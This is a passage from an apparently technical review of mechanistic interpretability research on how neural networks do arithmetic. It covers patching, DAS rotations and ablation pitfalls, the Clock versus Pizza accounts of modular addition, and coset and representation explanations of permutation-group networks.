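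The next experiment applied the directions learned for one task to another, on a scale where random directions score 0% and the directions learned for the second task score 100%. Between addition and subtraction in the same format, the directions scored 77.3% without adjustment, and fitting a rotation and a change of scale raised this only to 82.8%. Changing between text and images mattered much more, as described earlier under similarity measures. In that case, neither a random rotation nor rescaling alone restored the effect.

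The shared directions might reflect only the digit the model is about to write. To test this, Juan and colleagues split the 22 directions into nine that strongly affect the choice of the next digit and 13 that the output layer can't read. Removing the nine cut the swaps' success rate to under 1%, whereas removing nine random directions left it at 34–79%.

Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and the other 13 directions affect the following digit. Swapping them alone produced the donor's complete answer in only 3–6% of cases. But when Juan and colleagues took the nine directions from a prompt with the answer 52 and the 13 from one with the answer 57, the model usually wrote 57. Across such pairs, it wrote the number supplied by the 13 directions in 69% of cases, compared with 9% when those directions came from an unrelated number. A second model, Ministral-3-14B, gave similar results.

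These edits take place in layer 43 of 48, at the last position before the model writes its answer. They show that addition and subtraction largely share a format for the result, but the two operations could still calculate it differently in earlier layers. Multiplication may differ, since Juan and colleagues found that its representations were more spread out and changed with depth.

### Attention heads in modular exponentiation

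In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained a network to calculate aᵇ modulo c, with a and b up to one million and c up to 100. An encoder reads the problem, and a four-layer decoder writes the answer. The best version got about 80% of test problems right. PCA plots of its number embeddings, coloured by properties such as parity and smallest prime factor, showed no clear clusters, so the team turned to patching.

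"Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers" uses 100 pairs of prompts to look for a circuit, a part of the network that is supposed to be able to do the task by itself. For each attention head in the decoder, the experiment replaced the head's self-attention output with its output from the other prompt in the pair and measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed. The heads whose effect exceeded a threshold formed the circuit, which consisted of all the heads in the last layer. This circuit matched the full network's accuracy on ordinary exponentiation, where aᵇ is smaller than c and no reduction modulo c is needed.

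The result is weak evidence that exponentiation happens in the last layer. The patches left the encoder, the MLPs and the attention from decoder to encoder untouched, so these parts could have done most of the computation. The encoder is also the decoder's only source of information about the problem. If the answer is a single token, as it should be for results below 100 in the paper's number format, the first layer of decoder self-attention receives the same starting symbols for every problem. Patching that layer therefore can't have any effect, whatever the network has learned.

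The description of the test is also unclear. Africa and colleagues write that they patched the selected heads when evaluating the circuit. To show that these heads are sufficient, they would need to patch all the others. If they did replace the selected heads' outputs with those from another problem and accuracy stayed the same, the heads may not be needed. The paper also gives conflicting conditions for the prompts, one with c larger than aᵇ and one with c smaller. It reports no comparison with an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

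### Edits outside the network's normal range

An edited vector can be unlike anything the network produces by itself, and the network's response to it may then reveal little about normal operation. The patched circle in the three-frequency example creates such a vector. Stronger edits move the vector even further from normal. Levy and Geva multiplied the reversed digit coordinates by 19, the largest factor they found at which the model still answered with a number. Feucht and colleagues scaled the waves to ten times their normal size when editing them with probes, and they suggest that the waves alone may not fully override the rest of the calculation.

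Testing a specific prediction offers some protection against mistaking general damage to the network for a meaningful effect. Damage can easily produce wrong answers, but it is unlikely to change 375 to 325 and make similar changes to a tenth of all numbers. The control should be an equally large edit in random directions, because a smaller one may have no effect just because of its size. Swapping values between two real prompts is safer than scaling them up because each part of the new vector has a normal size, although the combination may still be new. For ablation, replacing an activation with its average is usually less disruptive than setting it to zero if the unit is rarely near zero.

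### Backup components

Ablation can also miss a part that the network uses, because other parts may compensate. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small names the right person in a sentence. When they removed the attention heads that normally supply the name, other heads took over.

Even an ideal adder with the three circles has some redundancy. It still gets every sum right if we remove the circle for frequency 2 or the one for frequency 8, so those two would seem useless if we judged by accuracy alone. Removing the circle for frequency 47 does cause errors, because each right answer then ties with the number 56 away.

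However, removing either of the first two circles reduces the right answer's lead in score from 0.23 to about 0.13 or 0.14. It therefore helps to measure loss or score differences as well as accuracy, and to remove components in groups as well as one at a time. Another useful test is to keep only the suspected components in a layer. Feucht and colleagues did this with their 28 units, but only within one MLP, so backups in other layers could still contribute. Such backups may explain why the model still got 24% of sums right without the 28 units.

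### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching a subspace can change the answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. For example, suppose a vector has two entries. The first is 1 when a sum is even and −1 when it is odd, but no later weights use it. The second is 0 for every prompt, but setting it to 1 would push the network towards an even answer through later weights. A different part of the network normally computes whether the sum is even.

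Copying the whole vector from an even sum to an odd one changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), but the answer stays the same because no later computation uses the first entry. Patching only along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 changes the vector to (0, 1) by the DAS formula, and the answer switches to even. DAS could choose this direction because patching along it gives the predicted answer, even though the network never uses the second entry in normal operation.

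A subspace patch that works where copying the whole vector doesn't is a warning sign. Feucht and colleagues' results for the last token partly pass this check. Whole-vector patches transferred the result from about layer 18 onwards, and for weekdays they transferred the number added in 81% of cases at layer 15. But they couldn't isolate the starting weekday or month at that position, so the evidence for it depends much more on DAS.

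A failed whole-vector patch doesn't prove that the pathway is dormant. Here it may have failed because the vector already contained the number being added when the starting value arrived, so copying the whole vector replaced both. The analyst can also check whether the chosen directions vary across ordinary prompts and whether later weights read the part that varies. In the two-entry example, later weights read none of the part that varies.

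### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS assumes that a quantity lies along a few straight directions, but some representations may be curved. More flexible maps between a network's vectors and an algorithm's variables could capture curved representations. However, Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that if these maps are unrestricted, almost any network can appear to implement almost any algorithm.

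Like an unrestricted readout, such a map can act as a lookup table if every prompt gives a different vector. It can identify both prompts in a swap, compute the algorithm's answer, and return a vector that makes the network output it. The test then succeeds whether or not the network uses the algorithm, so perfect interchange intervention accuracy is weak evidence unless the map is simple.

The rotations in DAS are much more limited but still leave considerable freedom. Choosing eight directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional vectors involves 32,704 adjustable numbers, and Feucht and colleagues had 3,584 training pairs per task. They tested on 512 other pairs, but the model answers only 188 of the month questions correctly, so nearly every question in the test pairs must also have appeared in training. High test accuracy therefore shows that R works for new combinations of these questions,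 but doesn't show that it works for new questions.

Holding out whole questions or values, as Juan and colleagues did when they fitted rotations between tasks, would make the test stricter. Training DAS on a network with random weights, or for an algorithm the network is known not to use, would show how much of the accuracy comes from the search itself.

Even a very simple map can't distinguish two hypotheses that predict the same answers. In the month questions, swapping in a result vector that stores 14 always gives the same month as swapping in one that stores February. Patching the vector into an ordinary addition prompt distinguishes the two, because the model should then answer 14 if the vector contains the sum and 2 if it contains only the month's number. Feucht and colleagues fixed their directions before running this test, so DAS could not have fit them to the test's answers.

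## One task, several algorithms: where the kinds of evidence disagreed

Researchers have disagreed about what even very small networks compute. Two disputes are well documented, one about modular addition and one about multiplying permutations. In each, all sides studied networks trained on the same task, so the disputes also show how much such networks can differ.

### Two ways to add on a circle

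Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention they fixed so that both inputs always got equal weight. Both networks placed the numbers on circles in the embedding.

The Clock is the Fourier procedure that Nanda and colleagues had described, which gives the candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is 2πk/59 for a circle with frequency k. It has to multiply the inputs' coordinates, but fixed attention can only add the two vectors, so the Pizza starts from their midpoint:

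(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the summed angle, or in the opposite direction if the first cosine is negative. On a 12-hour dial, for example, 2 + 3, 1 + 4 and 11 + 6 all give 5, and their three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the points closer to that line than to any other form two opposite slices of the dial.

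To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the angle. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t. If the midpoint is (x, y), then

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b)).

The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. Together they give c the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

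Two MLP units can compute an absolute value, since |x| is the positive part of x plus the positive part of −x. The Pizza's score is therefore the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the inputs. When the inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, this factor is close to zero, so the circle provides almost no information. Other circles can compensate, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

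### Gradients, distances and isolated circles

Zhong and colleagues derived two measures from these formulas. One of them, gradient symmetricity, uses the direction in which a small change to an input's vector would raise the score of c fastest. It is the cosine similarity between the directions for a and b, averaged over many choices of a, b and c. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the directions are the same and the measure is 1. For a Clock, the cosine similarity on a single circle is cos(w(a − b)), which averages 0 over all pairs.

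Distance irrelevance uses only the scores of the right answers. It groups the input pairs by a − b, averages the standard deviations of the scores within each group, and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs. An ideal Pizza gives 0, because its scores are constant within each group. An ideal Clock gives every right answer the same score, so the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. In a real Clock network, the ratio depends entirely on the network's imperfections.

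| Measure | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

For the last row, Zhong and colleagues intervened on the embedding by keeping only its leading principal components. With a single circle kept, the network with fixed attention got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. The accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on a − b.

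*The Clock and the Pizza* also compared both formulas with all the scores of the fixed-attention network after isolating one circle. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 75%. Because the two formulas share a factor, the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a perfect Pizza, so the 75% doesn't partially support the Clock.

The gradient symmetricity of 0.33 suggests that the network with ordinary attention was not a pure Clock. When Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention, networks changed from Pizza-like to Clock-like as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share to change. The researchers suggest some networks may be hybrids.

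Only 34% of their one-layer transformers and 6–12% of the deeper ones passed their test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. But the test may also reject embeddings that do consist of circles. It requires each of the first four principal components to be almost a pure wave, and circles of nearly equal size can mix in the principal components, as in the three-frequency example.

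### Approximate remainders

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken and colleagues, describes the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of one algorithm, which builds on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine its remainder modulo 91. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 with remainder 3 modulo 7 and remainder 10 modulo 13. We can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the number from 0 to 90 that matches both results.

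In a network for addition modulo 66, a wave with frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so it has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6. Because 67 is prime, no wave modulo 67 repeats exactly in fewer than 67 numbers, but frequency 11 nearly repeats every 6, which makes 55, 61, 0, 6 and 12 neighbours on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency gives some candidate answers higher scores than others, and the right answer is the one that scores high at every frequency.

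According to a theorem by McCracken and colleagues, four random frequencies modulo 113 are enough to put the right answer, which scores 4, more than 0.4 ahead of every wrong answer at least half the time. They also replaced the units in the first layer with fitted sums of a wave in a and a wave in b. After this replacement, networks with one to four layers still answered every test sum correctly in many training settings. In transformers, the later layers also needed waves in a + b. Modulo 66, all the architectures favoured frequencies that give exact remainders, as the theory suggests.

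The shared algorithm is very general. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They also prove that first-layer units respond only on approximate cosets, but this follows almost directly from the definition, since any wave is positive on a run of neighbouring points on its circle. The algorithm doesn't specify how a network combines its two inputs, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. It would also describe multiplication with the numbers in discrete-log order.

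### Counting holes

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a team that includes McCracken, went further and argued that trained networks don't use the Clock at all. Their argument concerns the input to each unit in the first MLP layer, before the unit replaces negative values with zero. They model this input as

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ),

where θ_a is 2πfa/n and φ and ψ are the unit's starting angles. If φ = ψ, the input equals

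(cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ.

It then depends only on the sum of the two vectors, and the points for all pairs (a, b) fill a disc. If the two starting angles vary independently across units, the layer keeps the positions of a and b separate, and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A Clock would produce a circle, because all pairs with the same sum would share a point.

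Topology distinguishes these shapes by their Betti numbers, which count separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities:

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Cavities | What the layer would contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 | The sum of the two vectors |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 | The sum of the two angles |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 | Both angles separately |

A finite set of points has no holes, so persistent homology joins all points closer than some distance r and tracks the holes that appear and disappear as r grows. For example, the twelve hour marks on a clock face of radius 1 stay separate until r reaches 0.52, when neighbouring marks join into a loop. The loop lasts until r reaches 1.73, when triangles across the face fill it in. Analysts treat holes that last this long as part of the shape and usually treat short-lived ones as noise.

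Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 100 networks for each combination of architecture and depth. With either kind of attention, the first layer mostly gave a disc. Networks without attention that received the two vectors side by side gave a torus. The researchers also downloaded Clock and Pizza networks from Zhong and colleagues and plotted one group of units from each. Two principal components explained over 99% of the variance in each group. The final scores mostly formed a circle. Some came out as discs, but the program had missed a small hole in every one the researchers checked by hand.

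Betti numbers don't depend on which input labels which point, so, like singular values, they can't distinguish representations that differ only in their labels. For example, two partner networks from the renaming argument, one for addition modulo 112 and one for multiplication modulo 113, have the same Betti numbers.

### What the Clock and Pizza accounts still disagree about

The accounts contradict each other about the layer after attention. Zhong and colleagues expected it to contain the sum of the angles in a Clock network, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found something much closer to the sum of the vectors. Their theorem can't settle this by itself, because it assumes that the units compute a wave in a plus a wave in b. Such a sum can never depend on a + b alone, so the assumption already excludes the Clock, and the support for their account comes from their measurements.

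Even then, a small part of the variance could matter, as it did for the hard features that Lampinen and colleagues studied. The replacement experiment by McCracken and colleagues partly addresses this concern, because accuracy stayed high when they kept only the fitted waves in a and b.

Fixed and ordinary attention still lead to measurable differences. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the earlier measures and compared their distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions. The discrepancy was 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which they label a very strong difference, 0.21 for distance irrelevance, and only 0.02–0.03 for the positions where units respond most strongly. They nevertheless describe the two architectures as "very close to each other under all metrics". They also report that ordinary attention gives some units an additional wave in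 a + b.

Neither gradient symmetricity nor distance irrelevance separated every pair of networks, so labeling a single network a Clock or a Pizza is uncertain. The results fit a continuous range better than two distinct kinds. The networks share circular embeddings and a similar first layer, but differ in how strongly their scores depend on the distance between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues' network with ordinary attention was just as accurate for numbers on nearly opposite sides of an isolated circle, where the vectors sum to nearly zero. This is still hard to explain if the networks only add vectors.

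### Representations or cosets for permutations

There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one after another has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Mathematicians call this system of permutations S₅ and the combination of two permutations their product. Unlike in addition, the order can change the result. A network trained on S₅ has to complete a table with 120 × 120 entries.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks learn such tables with group representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying the matrices for x and y gives the matrix for their product. Irreducible representations cannot be split into smaller ones. For modular addition, they correspond to the waves of Fourier analysis, and multiplying their matrices adds angles, as in the Clock. In the proposed algorithm, the network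 looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the permutation whose matrix matches the result.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports a different algorithm for the same architecture and task. The permutations that keep the card in place 1 there form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives another. Its cosets divide all 120 permutations into five sets of 24, according to where the card that ends up in place 1 started.

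In one of their examples, a unit can be read as part of a test of whether the product moves the card in place 5 to place 1. The permutation that acts first moves this card to some intermediate place, and the second must move it from there to place 1. The unit receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on where the first permutation puts the card, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on the place from which the second permutation moves a card to place 1. These two values sum to zero exactly when the places match. The unit also outputs zero for negative sums, so a second unit with the opposite signs responds to those. If neither unit responds, the product passes the test. There are 25 combinations of starting and final place, and testing them all is enough to identify any permutation.

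Stander and colleagues found that over 99% of the units in 128 networks for S₅ and 100 for S₆ varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most were nearly constant on each coset. Removing the units without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks and at 98–99% in the other two. But this ablation can't distinguish an explanation based on cosets from one based on irreducible representations, because the same units fit both patterns. A function that is constant on each of a subgroup's cosets has a Fourier transform limited to certain representations, so the two patterns often occur together.

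Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks store or multiply representation matrices, apart from the +1 and −1 that mark even and odd permutations. They also tested predictions specific to cosets. Changing the sign of both inputs' contributions left accuracy at 100%, while changing the sign of only one reduced it to 0%. When they took the absolute value of each unit's input instead of setting negative values to zero, the average loss fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset explanation predicts this improvement because the absolute value is zero only when the places match.

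### Accuracy guarantees as a test of explanations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied Stander and colleagues' interventions to a network for which the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction as in the original study. Passing these tests is therefore only weak evidence for the coset explanation, although failing them would have counted strongly against it.

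Wu and colleagues found that both earlier teams had correctly described individual units but not how the units work together. In their explanation, a representation of S₅ rearranges a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced unit vectors in four dimensions. The network needs at least one unit for each ordered pair of vectors b and b′ from this set. Together the units give a candidate z the score

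−Σ (b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′) × max(0, v · (b − b′)),

where v is a fixed vector, x⁻¹ and y⁻¹ undo x and y, and the sum runs over all 25 pairs.

For the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity, so the first factor is b · b′, which is 1 if the two vectors are the same and −1/4 if they are different. Pairs of identical vectors have no effect because their second factor is zero, and all other pairs add to the score or leave it unchanged. For a wrong answer, the matrix for x⁻¹zy⁻¹ moves some b′ onto a different vector b, and some of these matches lower the score.

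This also explains why both patterns appear. The weights follow a single representation, and each input can contribute only five different values, one per coset. Wu and colleagues prove that a unit's weights for one input have this form exactly when they show both patterns. Their explanation also solves an earlier puzzle, why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so the common one needs at least 25 units and the rare one at least 100.

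To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. The program uses the explanation to build an idealised network. For each pair of inputs, it finds how far the right answer leads in the idealised network and sets an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead. If the lead is 10 and the limit is 7, the real network must be right, so the program counts the pair. If the limit is 12, the program doesn't count the pair. A false explanation can lower the guaranteed minimum but can't raise it above the network's true accuracy.

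Trying all 14,400 pairs gives the exact accuracy, so a useful explanation has to get close with less computation. The idealised network for the vector sets needs only one run, because its scores depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. For 100 networks trained on S₅, the average results were:

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | Not reported |
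| Vector sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantees average 50.4%, but they are near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. In 45 networks, Wu and colleagues found on inspection that the vector v was not constant or that some pairs of vectors were missing. The other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7%. High guarantees are strong evidence for the explanation in the networks that have them, but many networks remain unexplained, even though all 100 showed both the coset and the representation pattern.

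The 0% guarantee for cosets is weaker evidence. The calculation assumed the worst possible value for every property the coset explanation leaves open, and Wu and colleagues say some of these assumptions may have been unnecessarily strict. A guarantee of 0% can mean that an explanation is false or incomplete, or that the proof is too loose.

### Differences between networks with the same task

A difference between an addition network and a multiplication network is evidence of a task difference only if it is larger than the differences among networks trained on the same task. These can be large. In four networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 from different random seeds, the key frequencies were:

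| Seed | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 |
| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 |
| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 |

Only frequency 56 appears twice. Someone who trained one network per task could easily mistake such differences for an effect of the task. As with similarity scores, the comparison needs several networks per task. They all need the same architecture, because attention, width and depth each affected how Clock-like or circular Zhong and colleagues' networks were.

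Gradient symmetricity can't distinguish addition modulo 112 from multiplication modulo 113, even if we measure it in many networks. By the renaming argument, its distribution is the same for both tasks when we average over all inputs and answers. If an addition network scores 0.99 and a multiplication network scores 0.33, the reason could be that only one of them has fixed attention.

Distance irrelevance does use the labels, but it can mislead if we group the pairs by the wrong quantity. In a multiplication network that is an ideal Pizza in discrete-log order, the scores for right answers depend only on the ratio a/b modulo 113. Among pairs with the same nonzero difference a − b, every ratio except 1 occurs exactly once, so the scores vary almost as much within each group as they do overall. Distance irrelevance is then close to 1, which makes the network look like a Clock. Grouping the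 pairs by a/b instead gives 0, the correct value for a Pizza.
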